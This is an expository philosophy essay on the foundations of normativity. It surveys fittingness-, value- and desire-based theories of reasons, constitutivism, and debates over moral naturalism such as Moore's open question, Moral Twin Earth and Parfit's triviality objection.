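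According to *Fittingness and Good Reasoning*, some transitions in thought preserve fittingness without being good reasoning. This could happen if a belief is fitting when it is true. Suppose Mara moves directly from "my friend is waiting" to some difficult theorem in arithmetic. The theorem couldn't be false, so this step never leads from a true belief to a false one, but it is terrible reasoning. McHugh and Way could require each step to follow a pattern that a thinker could sensibly rely on. They would then need to explain what "sensibly" means without just saying that the reasoning is good.

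Love raises another difficulty. It seems fitting for a father to care more about his own daughter than about a stranger's child. If a thing's value depends on how much it is fitting to care about it, his daughter seems to be worth more than the other child, but he need not believe that. Someone who starts with reasons can say more simply that being her father gives him extra reasons to care. Supporters of fittingness can reply, for example by restricting value to what it is fitting for *anyone* to care about, but they too have a problem to solve.

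### Starting from value

Mara also plausibly has a reason to stop because something valuable is at stake. According to Maguire's *The Value-Based Theory of Reasons* (2016), the fact that an action would promote some state of affairs is a reason to do the action if and only if, and because, that state of affairs is valuable. Stopping would promote the cyclist's survival, which is valuable, so Mara has a reason to stop. Diving out of the window would promote your bones being broken, but that is no reason to dive. More valuable states of affairs provide weightier reasons.

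This theory explains well why some reasons overlap, as the two facts about Vic's pain do. If you waded into a pond to save a drowning child, you would ruin your shoes and lose $90 worth of footwear, but these facts don't count separately against wading in, because they concern the same loss.

Maguire also uses "promote" broadly, so that an action can promote something valuable just by being an instance of it. He recalls seeing a paraplegic woman slow traffic to a crawl by driving her wheelchair down the middle of Broadway, which he thought magnificent. If doing this was valuable in itself, she had a reason to do it whatever its effects. Similarly, if keeping promises is valuable in itself, Mara has a reason to meet her friend even if the friend would hardly notice her absence.

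Promises are still a problem for Maguire's theory, because by value he means *neutral* value, which doesn't depend on who is acting. Suppose that by breaking her promise, Mara could get two strangers to keep theirs. Two kept promises are presumably worth more than one, so on his theory she would have more reason to break her promise than to keep it. Most people think her own promise binds her in a way the strangers' promises don't. Maguire allows that someone could adapt the theory to use value relative to the agent, but he thinks this would lose the important insight that a drowning child's death is bad because of what it means for the child, and that its badness has nothing to do with whoever is walking past.

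Value also doesn't seem to explain every reason for an attitude. If a reliable friend tells you that the butler did it, you have a reason to believe that he did, even if believing it does no good and spoils your evening. Maguire therefore limits his theory to reasons for actions and other options that we can choose between. He thinks it could easily explain reasons like the demon's threat, where having an attitude would prevent something bad. But if value doesn't explain ordinary reasons for belief, it can't be what all reasons have in common.

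### Does anything have to come first?

Daniel Wodak, in *Who's on First?* (2020), doubts that any normative property is more basic than all the others. He compares being normative to being coloured. One ball is coloured because it is red and another because it is blue, but nobody thinks that red must be the fundamental colour from which all the others come. Likewise, facts about reasons, value and fittingness might each be normative in their own right. This is a serious possibility, especially since each of the other accounts handles some cases well and others badly. But reasons and value seem more closely connected than red and blue. If something is good, we usually have some reason to want it, and we would like to know why.

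Even if one normative property is more basic than the others, we can still ask what makes it normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to asking why a table is physical. We can answer that the table consists of atoms. If asked why atoms are physical, we might say that being physical is part of what it is to be an atom, but we have still learned something about tables. In the same way, reasons could be normative by their nature, and other things could be normative because of their connection to reasons.

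But saying only that authoritative reasons are basic doesn't explain how they differ from a chess player's reason to castle early. Philosophers who base reasons on the agent's own motives can at least explain the chess case. On their view, you have no authoritative reason to castle if castling wouldn't help you get anything you want.

### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could motivate her to do it. He counted loyalties, projects and emotional dispositions among these motives, as well as desires. He called reasons that meet this condition internal, and denied that there are external reasons, which would apply to people whatever their motives.

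Williams held that a desire doesn't give us a reason to act if it rests on a false belief. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He wants to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, but on Williams's view he has no reason to. A person can also have a reason she doesn't know about. If the man's neighbour would gladly give him some gin, he has a reason to knock on her door even if he has never thought of doing so.

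Williams's argument starts from the idea that if something is a reason for a person to act, she must be able to act for that reason. If she does, the reason must help explain her action, and nothing explains an intentional action unless it connects with something that motivates the agent. Williams discusses Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no amount of clear thinking from his own motives would lead him to enlist, Williams thinks his family is wrong to say that he has a reason to.

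Williams's view may sound right about Owen, but it is harder to accept in other cases. Williams imagined a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that would lead him to treat her better. We can call him cruel, selfish and many other things, but on Williams's view we can't truly say that he has a reason to change. Many people would say that his wife's misery is a reason for him to change, whether he cares about it or not.

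Christine Korsgaard pointed out in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) that Williams's condition doesn't settle such cases by itself, because the answer depends on what sound deliberation can achieve. If it only corrects factual errors and finds means to our ends, the husband may have no reason to be kinder. But if anyone who deliberated soundly would recognise the claims of other people, he does have a reason. The word "sound" is therefore normative unless Williams can list in descriptive terms what sound deliberation involves. He gave examples, including using one's imagination and working out how to fit one's projects together, but said that there is no fixed limit to what deliberation may include, so his account is not wholly descriptive as it stands.

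### Ronnie, Bradley and the party

Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, defends the simpler view that all of a person's reasons can be explained by what they want. Philosophers call such theories "Humean" after David Hume. In one example, there will be dancing at a party tonight. Ronnie loves to dance, Bradley can't stand it, and we know of no other difference between them. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, but it is a reason for Bradley to stay away. The obvious explanation is that they want different things.

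Olson quotes his definition, which in slightly simpler words is that a fact R is a reason for a person X to do an action A when X has a desire whose object is some proposition *p*, and R helps explain why X's doing A promotes *p*. An action promotes *p* if it makes *p* more likely than it would be if X did nothing. In Ronnie's case, *p* is the proposition that he dances. Going to the party makes that more likely, and the fact that there will be dancing there helps explain why.

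Schroeder's definition treats Ronnie's desire as a background condition, like Dancy's enablers, rather than as part of his reason. He thinks this matches how people deliberate, since Ronnie can decide to go by thinking about the dancing, not himself. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Schroeder's book *Slaves of the Passions* questions this argument. Someone who reminds himself each morning that he likes coffee before going out to buy some is wasting his time, but he isn't deliberating badly. Perhaps we leave our desires out of deliberation only because they are too obvious to mention.

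Unlike Williams's account, this one is wholly descriptive. It uses only desire, explanation and probability, none of which seems to be normative. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, says that to have a reason is just to have the relevant psychology. He also wants to explain every other normative property in terms of reasons. So he agrees with Scanlon and Parfit that reasons are the most basic normative things, but he thinks something further makes a fact a reason.

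*A New Theory of Humean Reasons?* objects that Schroeder's definition has trouble with actions that are themselves what the agent wants to do. Once Ronnie is at the party, he has a reason to dance. By the definition, this reason must help to explain why his dancing promotes his dancing, and it is hard to think of a fact that does. According to Olson, Schroeder allows such a fact to explain itself as a trivial limiting case, but most philosophers deny that anything explains itself.

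### Too few reasons

The most familiar objection to desire-based theories is that they leave out reasons that everyone has. Suppose Liz doesn't care about morality, other people's pain or anyone's approval. If torturing children is wrong, she still seems to have a reason not to do it. But if reasons depend on desires, and people can desire almost anything, it is hard to see how there could be a reason that everyone has.

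Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from this. On one reading of his argument, Mackie inferred that nothing is really wrong. Gilbert Harman inferred that wrongness is relative to people with the right motives. Foot concluded that an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it. Others conclude that the desire-based theory is false.

Schroeder replies that different desires can give us the same reason. Susan wants a cup of coffee, and she also wants to talk about philosophy with colleagues, who gather where there is coffee. Either desire makes the fact that there is coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, so she would still have the reason if she lost one of them. If every possible desire supported a certain reason, everyone would have that reason whatever they wanted, although each person would have it because of some desire.

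For this to work, it must be very easy for an action to promote a desire. Schroeder supports this with an example in which you are driving home and want to arrive by six. An ugly route will certainly get you there in time, a scenic route certainly won't, and a third route, just as scenic, gives you a fifty-fifty chance. Surely you have some reason to take the third route, since it is better than the scenic route in one respect and no worse in any other. The same seems true if the chance is only one per cent. So an action can promote a desire even if it hardly helps, and Schroeder thinks it is not very implausible that acting morally promotes nearly any desire to this small extent.

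Suppose that all Mara wants is a quiet life. Stopping for the cyclist might slightly raise her chances of having one, perhaps because people are less likely to cause trouble for someone who helps others. This could give her a weak reason to stop, but the cyclist's injury seems to give her a strong one. The problem comes from what Schroeder calls Proportionalism, the principle that a reason is weightier when the desire behind it is stronger and when the action does more to promote that desire. Schroeder rejects this principle, so he can say that a weak desire sometimes explains a very weighty reason, even when the action barely promotes that desire.

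Schroeder accepts that he still has to explain how every desire comes to support the particular reasons that morality seems to give us. Even if he can, his explanation may not satisfy people who think he is wrong to ground those reasons in desires. They think the cyclist's pain counts in favour of stopping because of what it is like for her. Treating Mara's desire for a quiet life as only a background condition does little to answer their objection, since that desire still explains why the pain is a reason.

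### Too many reasons

Schroeder's theory makes reasons so easy to come by that some of its implications sound false. He imagines a cousin, Lucille, who wants to be a successful axe-murderer, and an aunt, Margaret, who wants to recreate on Mars a picture from a Martha Stewart catalogue. On his theory, Lucille has a reason to sharpen her axe, and Margaret has a reason to build a spacecraft in her back garden. The theory also implies that you have a reason to eat your car, since it contains plenty of iron.

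Schroeder thinks claims like "there is a reason to eat your car" are true but misleading. We usually mention reasons to help people decide what to do, so we mention only those worth considering. If someone says there is a reason to eat your car but doesn't say what it is, you naturally suppose he has a fairly good one in mind. The claim sounds slightly less crazy once he mentions the iron in the car, and less crazy still when he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get. We would expect this if the claim first sounded false because of what it suggested rather than what it literally meant.

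The explanation works well for the car, but it depends on rejecting Proportionalism. Otherwise, Lucille's strong desire would give her a weighty reason to stake out her victims, and if she wanted nothing else as much, it might even follow that she ought to do it. Olson raises a case that is harder to accept. The law of gravity helps to explain why moving my arm in a certain way will get me a sip of coffee, so on Schroeder's definition the law is a reason to move my arm. Calling this reason extremely weak may not help, because it isn't clear why it would be any weaker than the fact that there is coffee in the cup, which plays a similar part in the explanation.

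Schroeder says that a reason's weight depends on how much weight we *ought* to give it in deliberation, rather than on the strength of the desire. In his book he explains this "ought" in terms of further reasons for giving a consideration more or less weight, until we reach a point where all the reasons are on one side. *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2014) argues that the account faces a problem of vacuity, meaning that it may fail to assign any weights. If we have some reason to do nearly anything, we may never reach a point where all the reasons are on one side.

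Some sympathetic critics think Schroeder should have kept the link with desire. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* argues that the link is intuitive and that Schroeder gives no good reason to abandon it. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argues that he can't fully abandon it. Suppose you have a 50 per cent chance of getting what you want if you do nothing. One action would lower the chance to 49 per cent and another would raise it to 51 per cent. On Schroeder's definition, your desire gives you no reason to do the first and some reason to do the second, so you have more reason to do the second. The same argument works for any two actions that promote a desire to different degrees, if we choose a starting chance between the chances they would produce. Schroeder could reply that this fixes the weights only in such cases, but it would be strange if you stopped having more reason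 to take the more effective action as soon as the starting chance was a little lower.

Olson has a more general doubt. Schroeder says that someone who uses "God" to mean love does not believe in God just because she believes in love, since atheists believe in love too. Similarly, people who deny that there are any reasons can accept that some facts help to explain why actions make desired outcomes more likely. If that is all there is to being a reason, the definition may have replaced reasons with something else instead of explaining them.

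### What we would want if we were rational

Many people would say that Lucille's problem is her desire. We can all have desires we would be better off without. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one, and it isn't obvious that the craving gives him a reason to smoke. Drawing on Harry Frankfurt's work on such conflicts, one might say that a desire gives us reasons only if our higher-order desires don't oppose it. Or one might look to the desires we would have under better conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Richard Brandt's suggestion that what matters is what a person would want if she were fully informed and vividly aware of all the relevant facts.

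Brandt's conditions are descriptive, because being informed and thinking vividly are ordinary psychological matters. It is less clear why meeting them should give my desires any authority. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that reasons come from our attitudes should prefer improved attitudes to actual ones. We normally trust people who see in good light because they see more accurately what is already there. If there are no reasons until our attitudes create them, it is hard to say what better-informed attitudes are more accurate about. A defender can reply that we already care whether our desires rest on mistakes, as the man with the petrol would. This is a fair answer for simple factual mistakes, but not for more ambitious improvements.

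In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that what I have reason to do is what I would want myself to do if I were fully rational. My fully rational self advises me on what to do in my actual state, which may differ from what he would do himself. Suppose I have lost a game of squash and am so angry that I might hit my opponent if I got near him. A fully rational version of me would not be angry and would cross the court to shake his hand. But my rational self would want me, in my actual state, to leave at once, so I have a reason to leave.

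Smith also held that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation, since each would revise their desires into a coherent and unified whole. If so, even Lucille has a reason not to kill people, because a fully rational Lucille would not want to. But it is hard to see why people must converge, since two people could start with very different desires, make them perfectly coherent and still disagree. Smith accepted that without this convergence, there would be no reasons of the kind we take ourselves to have.

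Whether Smith's account is wholly descriptive depends on what "fully rational" means. If it just means "responding correctly to one's reasons", the account is circular. If it means having true beliefs and coherent desires, the account is descriptive, but the argument that everyone would converge becomes much weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account of practical rationality as naturalistic, and coherence among desires seems psychological. But Smith said that his analysis summarised our ideas about rationality without defining it in other terms.

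Sharon Street does not assume that everyone's judgements about reasons would converge. She holds that something is a reason for you when the judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgements about reasons. For example, if you think you have a reason to catch a train and realise that you can catch it only by running, the judgement that you have no reason at all to run would not survive. Street says that this standard comes from what it is to make judgements about reasons. Someone who knew that she could catch the train only by running, and still saw no reason at all to run, would not really think that she had a reason to catch it.

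Street's hardest case, which she takes from Allan Gibbard, is a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has made no factual mistakes, and nothing else he values counts against torturing people. Street accepts that he has a reason to torture them. To make this easier to believe, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that real cruel people usually have other concerns that conflict with their cruelty, so we may be thinking of someone like that when we insist that Caligula has a reason to stop. A truly coherent Caligula would be more like a visitor from another planet, and we would still have every reason to fight him and lock him up.

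Our reasons to lock him up don't remove the difficulty, because most people also think that his victims' agony counts against what *he* is doing. Street would say that we should give up this belief, and she has a separate argument, from evolution, against reasons that are independent of our attitudes. Whether her own account is wholly descriptive depends on the standard of scrutiny. She means this standard to follow from what normative judgement is, so that it assumes nothing about what anyone ought to think. But a critic can ask whether we can explain what it is to judge that something is a reason without using the notion of a reason.

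### What agency requires

Korsgaard thinks that desires are not the source of reasons, because wanting something gives us a reason to pursue it only if it is valuable or would help to promote something valuable. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she instead traces reasons to practical identity, the descriptions under which we value ourselves. Someone who values being a parent, for example, has reasons to act as parents should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a practical identity gives a person reasons only if it is compatible with everyone else's. This would exclude the identity of a gangster who values being one, and also Caligula's, if he has one.

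A drifter who values nothing about his life seems to have no practical identity, yet he still has a reason to step out of the way of a lorry. Korsgaard replies that nobody can do without one identity, that of a creature who acts for reasons. Creatures who can step back from their desires need reasons in order to act, and in acting for reasons they value themselves as creatures of that kind. She also argues that what someone does counts as an action only if it accords with norms that any rational agent could accept.

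David Velleman takes a similar approach but asks less of agents. He compares action with belief. Belief aims at the truth, so a false belief is defective by the standards of belief itself. Velleman argues that agents also aim to know what they are doing, and that this aim determines what counts as a reason. If Mara thinks of herself as someone who helps people in trouble, stopping would make sense to her, and she would find it hard to understand herself if she walked on.

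Enoch objected to accounts of this kind in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if Velleman is right that nobody counts as an agent without this aim, someone could reply that she would be just as happy to be a "shmagent", a being who is very like an agent but lacks the aim, and who performs "shmactions" rather than actions. Similarly, if a man moves chess pieces around without caring about checkmate, telling him that he isn't really playing chess doesn't give him a reason to start. Enoch argues that the rules of agency would have authority over us only if we had some reason to be agents, and the account can't assume such a reason because it was supposed to explain where reasons come from.

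In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Luca Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess because we can decide whether to play chess by thinking about our other reasons, but nobody can decide from outside agency whether to be an agent. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is something agents do. Velleman similarly replies that the question makes sense only to someone who already has the aim it challenges.

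Enoch answered in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) that being unable to avoid something doesn't give us a reason to do it well. If we could never stop playing chess, we might still not care about winning. This seems right about chess, but his opponents can reply that agency is different. A chess player can have reasons that don't come from the game, whereas they deny that there are any reasons that don't come from agency. On their view, nothing further could make it matter, or fail to matter, whether we exercise agency well. Anyone who insists that something further must do this is assuming that their theory is false. The shmagent therefore doesn't refute their theory, although she does show how much depends on the claim that agency is inescapable.

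That claim is most plausible when agency requires little. It is hard to imagine acting without any idea of what one is doing, and if the aim Velleman attributes to agents is an ordinary psychological fact about them, his account could be wholly descriptive. But a perfectly coherent Caligula may understand his own actions very well, and so meet Velleman's requirement. Korsgaard's requirement would exclude him, since other people could hardly accept his principles, but it is much less obvious that acting requires meeting it. Her account also keeps a normative term, because it appeals to norms that a *rational* agent could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone trying to explain normativity still has to say what makes those norms binding.

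## Could normative facts be descriptive facts?

On Schroeder's theory, the fact that Mara has a reason to stop is a descriptive fact about what she wants and what would help her get it. Other naturalists don't appeal to her desires. They might say that to be good is to be pleasant, or that what Mara ought to do is whatever would produce the most happiness. G. E. Moore thought a single argument would defeat every proposal of this kind.

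### Moore's open question

Moore gave the argument in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought that "good" either stands for something complex, as "horse" does, or means nothing, or stands for something simple that nobody can define. Shackel (2021) explains that Moore meant to establish the last by eliminating the other two.

Moore began with a definition he considered one of the more plausible, that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. He observed that even if we desire to desire knowledge, we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire knowledge. On the proposed definition, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire knowledge, and nobody who asks the original question has anything so complicated in mind. Similarly, someone who wonders whether pleasure is good is not wondering whether pleasure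 is pleasant. Moore added that since these questions make sense, "good" must mean something.

The argument usually appears in a more general form:

1. Suppose "good" means the same as some descriptive expression, D.
2. Then nobody who understands both expressions and knows that a thing is D can wonder whether it is good, just as nobody who knows that a man is a bachelor can wonder whether he is unmarried.
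3. But whatever D is, people who understand both expressions can know that a thing is D and still wonder whether it is good.
4. So "good" does not mean the same as any descriptive expression.

Moore went further and concluded that goodness itself is different from every descriptive property. This doesn't follow, since two concepts can refer to the same property, as with water and H2O.

Even the conclusion about meaning is open to doubt. Mathematicians worked with continuous curves long before anyone stated the modern definition of continuity, and a student who understands that definition can still wonder whether it is correct. So the second premise seems to hold only for obvious definitions. *Against Synthetic Ethical Naturalism* (2006) attributes this criticism to Michael Smith and agrees with him that Moore showed only that no reductive analysis of moral terms is obvious. The third premise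 also depends on a small sample, because Moore invited his readers to try each suggested definition in turn, and nobody can try them all.

Naturalists still have to explain why people seem able to go on wondering what Mara ought to do, however much descriptive information they have about her choice. Frank Jackson's explanation is that the correct definition is too complicated to be obvious. Richard Boyd thinks that reflecting on the word "good" will never reveal what goodness is, and that we have to investigate it as chemists investigated water.

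### Jackson's network of definitions

Jackson proposed in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) that we define all our moral terms together. He starts with folk morality, which is ordinary people's moral beliefs. Some of these beliefs link descriptive facts to moral words, such as the belief that killing people is normally wrong. Others link moral words to one another (if you have a right, other people have duties to respect it) or link moral judgements to action (someone who judges that she ought to help is usually moved to help). People criticise and revise these beliefs over time. Mature folk morality is the theory they would end up with, and Jackson defines each moral term by its place in that theory.

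The method comes from David Lewis, and a detective story shows how it works. A detective announces that three people robbed a bank: one drove the car, the driver's sister opened the safe, and a man who owed money to both of them planned it. She doesn't name anyone, but if exactly one trio fits the whole story, she has identified each robber by saying how they are related to each other and to the robbery.

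Mature folk morality would be a much longer story of the same kind. We can write it as M(right, good, fair, ...) and replace the moral words with variables to get M(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...). If exactly one set of properties fits this description, then for an act to be right is for it to have the property that takes the place of x₁. This definition contains no moral words. If that property turns out to be producing the most happiness, then being right is producing the most happiness. Jackson also argues, from supervenience, that only a descriptive property could fit.

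This explains why Moore's question seems open. We haven't yet finished the debate that would give us mature folk morality, so we can't write the definition down. Even if we could, it would be so long that a person who understood the word "right" might not recognise it as its definition.

The account depends on people's moral beliefs eventually converging. Jackson hoped that they would, but he accepted that if different groups ended up with different mature moralities, those groups would mean different things by their moral words. He also has to say what counts as maturity. If a mature morality is one that people reach by reasoning *well*, the definition still contains a normative word. If it is whatever people would believe after arguing for long enough, it is hard to see why their beliefs couldn't get worse.

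Smith raised a more technical problem for definitions of this kind. Suppose we defined the colours only by their relations to each other, saying for example that orange lies between red and yellow. The description might still fit if we moved every colour one place round the colour wheel. A network of moral terms could have the same defect unless enough of it connects to descriptive facts. Jackson's network includes such connections, but the more of them he builds into the meaning of "right", the harder it is for people with unusual moral views to mean the same thing by it as everyone else.

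### Goodness as something like health

Philosophers call Boyd's approach Cornell realism, after the university where he taught. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) aims to show that the view is plausible, not to prove it. He compares goodness with health. No single feature makes someone healthy. Sleeping soundly, having a strong heart and resisting infection tend to occur together, partly because each helps to maintain the others. We can learn from medical research which features belong in this cluster, and the results are sometimes surprising. Some people would be neither clearly healthy nor clearly unhealthy even if we knew everything about them.

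In Boyd's view, goodness is also a cluster. People need food and medical care, and probably also friendship, cooperation, artistic expression and some control over their own lives. In moderation, satisfying one of these needs tends to help satisfy the others. Social arrangements such as democracy and habits such as mutual respect help hold the cluster together. Actions and policies are good to the extent that they promote these goods or the mechanisms that unite them. If Mara stopped, she would meet an urgent medical need and help sustain the practice of strangers helping one another.

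Needs can conflict. Boyd compares this to designing a car, where economy may conflict with performance or comfort. Good engineers balance these aims, and they also invent things that allow more of each. Boyd thinks moral progress works similarly, and that we learn from social experiments. On his account, people could see how deeply wrong slavery was only after they had learned something about human needs from the first limited democracies.

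Boyd also has to explain how the word "good" comes to refer to this cluster when most speakers have never heard of it. He answers that a word refers to a property when causal mechanisms tend to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property over time. People used "water" for H2O long before they knew any chemistry, because they could usually recognise water and passed on mostly accurate beliefs about it. Similarly, facts about human well-being have influenced what people call good.

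Boyd's view allows for serious mistakes about morality. Many people have thought that goodness depends on God's will, which is false if Boyd is right. Biologists before Darwin similarly thought that God had designed each species, yet they still learned a great deal about animals. The divine right of kings is a harder example, because the well-being of kings and aristocrats seems to be what influenced talk of rights in that case. Boyd replies that kings could profit from claiming a right only because people already connected rights with real human needs. This reply is ingenious, but it makes it hard to say how badly a society could misuse its moral words before they stopped referring to human well-being.

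Boyd thinks goodness is probably a physical property but denies that it needs a definition in the vocabulary of physics. Nicholas Sturgeon, another Cornell realist, doubted that naturalists must be able to state moral facts in non-moral words. If he is right, Mara's obligation could be a natural fact without being a descriptive one in the sense used here. Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, argues that this is impossible, because a natural fact is one we can state entirely in the language of psychology and the natural sciences. But Sturgeon used "natural" more loosely, for properties of the same general sort as those scientists investigate, so the disagreement is partly about the word. Boyd's own list of human needs is largely descriptive in any case.

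### Do moral facts explain anything?

If Boyd is right about reference, goodness must have effects, because it has to influence how people talk. Gilbert Harman had already questioned whether it does in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He imagines a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." He also imagines that you turn a corner, see some youths pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately see that this is wrong. We need to mention the proton to explain why the physicist thought what she did, but Harman says we can explain your judgement by mentioning only what the youths did and your own moral outlook. Whether the act really was wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation. If moral facts never help to explain what anyone observes, observation seems to give us no evidence that there are any.

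Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people give moral explanations all the time. For example, historians say that Hitler did what he did partly because he was morally depraved. We can test such an explanation by asking whether things would have gone differently if the moral fact had been different. A Hitler who was not depraved would not have ordered the same atrocities. Likewise, if the youths' act had not been wrong, it would have been a different sort of act. They might have been throwing water on a cat that was already burning, and then you wouldn't have thought they were doing anything wrong.

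Harman could ask us to imagine the same cruel act without its wrongness, but Sturgeon thinks this is impossible. He adds that the same test would unfairly count against protons, since the physicist would still have thought there was a proton if something else had produced an identical trail. In both cases we rely on a background theory to judge whether a fact explains an observation, and Harman relied on physics but set his moral beliefs aside.

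Sturgeon's test is too easy to pass, however. If a stone's shadow had not reached the window, the window would not have broken, but the shadow didn't break it. Harman's defenders can say that wrongness is like the shadow: it accompanies the cruelty, but the cruelty alone explains the observation. A naturalist has a good answer if the act's wrongness is its cruelty, or some larger property that includes it, because then the wrongness explains whatever the cruelty explains. So Sturgeon shows that naturalists can consistently say that moral facts explain observations, but he gives people who doubt the identity little reason to accept it.

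### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked Boyd's account of reference in a series of papers beginning in 1991. They adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet called Twin Earth where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Most philosophers agree that the inhabitants' word refers to XYZ. If an inhabitant says "water is not H2O", she is not disagreeing with anyone on Earth.

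On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" much as we do, to decide what to do, to criticise one another and to settle disputes. But suppose our use of the word responds to which acts have the best consequences, while theirs responds to which acts conform to certain strict duties. Horgan and Timmons suggest that this might be because people there are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than we are. On Boyd's theory, "right" would then refer to one property on Earth and a different one on Moral Twin Earth.

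Suppose a visitor from Earth says, "It is right to kill one innocent person to save five", and a twin says, "No, it isn't." Surely they disagree. But if their words referred to different properties, both statements could be true, and the two would disagree no more than people who use "water" for different liquids. Horgan and Timmons conclude that what causes people to use a moral word does not determine what it refers to.

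The argument also threatens Jackson's view, since the twins' mature folk morality could differ from ours. Elliott and Isserow (2024) think that naturalists can answer the argument, but they point out in *Moral Kombat* that Horgan and Timmons intended it for virtually any naturalist version of moral realism and later made Jackson's view their main target.

One response is that Boyd never held the theory under attack. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's account includes an epistemic constraint on reference. The property must not only cause people to use the word, but their use must also give them a way of finding out about the property. This constraint matters if the twins' use of "right" responds to strict duties without tending to become more accurate about anything. But a critic can add to the example that each community keeps getting better at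 recognising the acts that have the property causing its use of "right".

In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord suggests a larger change, which is to say that moral words refer to normatively significant kinds instead of the kinds that matter in scientific explanations. His reason is that we don't let scientists tell us what is good the way we let chemists tell us what water is. We revise our opinions about goodness when we change our moral theories. On his proposal, both communities could be talking about the same property, even if one of them is badly mistaken about it. This fits the way we argue about morality, but a naturalist then has to explain what makes a kind normatively significant.

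A naturalist could also accept that the two words refer to different properties but deny that this prevents disagreement. If I say "Let's go to the beach" and you say "Let's stay at home", we disagree, although neither of us has described anything. The visitor and the twin might disagree about what to do in the same way. This explains why their exchange feels like a real dispute, but the naturalist must then accept that when one calls an act "right" and the other denies it, both may be saying something true, which most realists wanted to avoid.

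### Reference magnets and rival concepts

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson defend a different answer, which draws on Lewis's idea of reference magnetism. Everything that people have called green so far is both green and "green if first observed before 2100, and otherwise blue". Our past use of the word fits both properties, but nobody thinks that "green" refers to the second. Lewis explains this by saying that some properties are more natural, or "elite", than others because they reflect real similarities between things. On his view, a word refers to the property that best combines fitting our use with being elite.

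If some moral property is highly elite, "right" could refer to it in both communities even though they use the word differently. Dunaway and McPherson think this also explains why some words change reference more easily than others. Where no elite property is nearby, a small change in use can give a word a new reference. For readers who dislike the metaphysics, they offer an alternative that explains why moral words seem so stable without assuming that they are.

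It is not obvious that any moral property is elite enough. Producing the best consequences and conforming to strict duties both look very complicated when described in terms of physics. If a property is elite because it is important in ethics, the twins can say that their property is the important one in their ethics. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, tries to get the same stability from a theory of interpretation and assumptions about what is actually right and wrong. Roughly, on such a theory, we should interpret people in the way that makes them most reasonable. If a community blames people for doing what it calls "wrong", its members will usually seem most reasonable if the word refers to acts that really are wrong. This avoids ranking properties by how elite they are, but it relies on facts about what is reasonable, which a naturalist would also have to reduce.

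Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a further problem, even if these accounts work for our actual words. Suppose another community has a concept, "ought\*", that plays the same part in their decisions as "ought" plays in ours but applies to different acts. Mara ought to stop, but she ought\* to walk on. Which concept should she follow? The answer is to stop if we are asking what she ought to do, and to walk on if we are asking what she ought\* to do. Many realists feel that reality itself must favour one of these answers, but it is hard to say what that means without using one of the two concepts.

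Eklund suggests that a concept's role in guiding decisions determines what it refers to. If so, "ought" and "ought*" could not have the same role but refer to different properties, so the rival concept he describes is impossible. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, doubts that facts about language can remove the difficulty. He imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the normative facts and all the facts that the twins' concepts describe. She would still have to decide which kind of knowledge to act on. This problem resembles Moore's question, but non-naturalists face it too. If there were a non-natural property of being what one ought to do, we could ask why Mara should care about it rather than its rival.

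### Would the identity be trivial?

Parfit's triviality objection, from the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), is that we could learn nothing important from a naturalist's identity claim. Suppose a naturalist claims that being what one ought to do is the same property as producing the most happiness. If there is only one property, we seem to learn only that producing the most happiness is producing the most happiness, which can't help anyone decide what to do. Yet the claim is supposed to be an important discovery that could change how people live.

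"Water is H2O" is informative even though it is about only one thing. Parfit argues that such claims inform us because they relate *different* properties. We learn that the liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst has a certain molecular structure. An identity claim about "ought" would be informative in the same way only if we recognised what we ought to do by some further property. If that property is normative, the naturalist has another normative property to explain.

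J. L. Dowell and David Sobel replied in 2017 that what we learn from an identity claim can depend on the conversation. *The Normative Property Dualism Argument* (Hambly 2025) gives a version of their example. Two people agree on a list of acts that someone ought to have done. They think that either all these acts maximise happiness or they all comply with Kant's categorical imperative. One of them finds out that the acts don't comply with the imperative and says, "Being what one ought to do is maximising happiness." The other learns something about the acts on the list, even if the sentence could not have been false.

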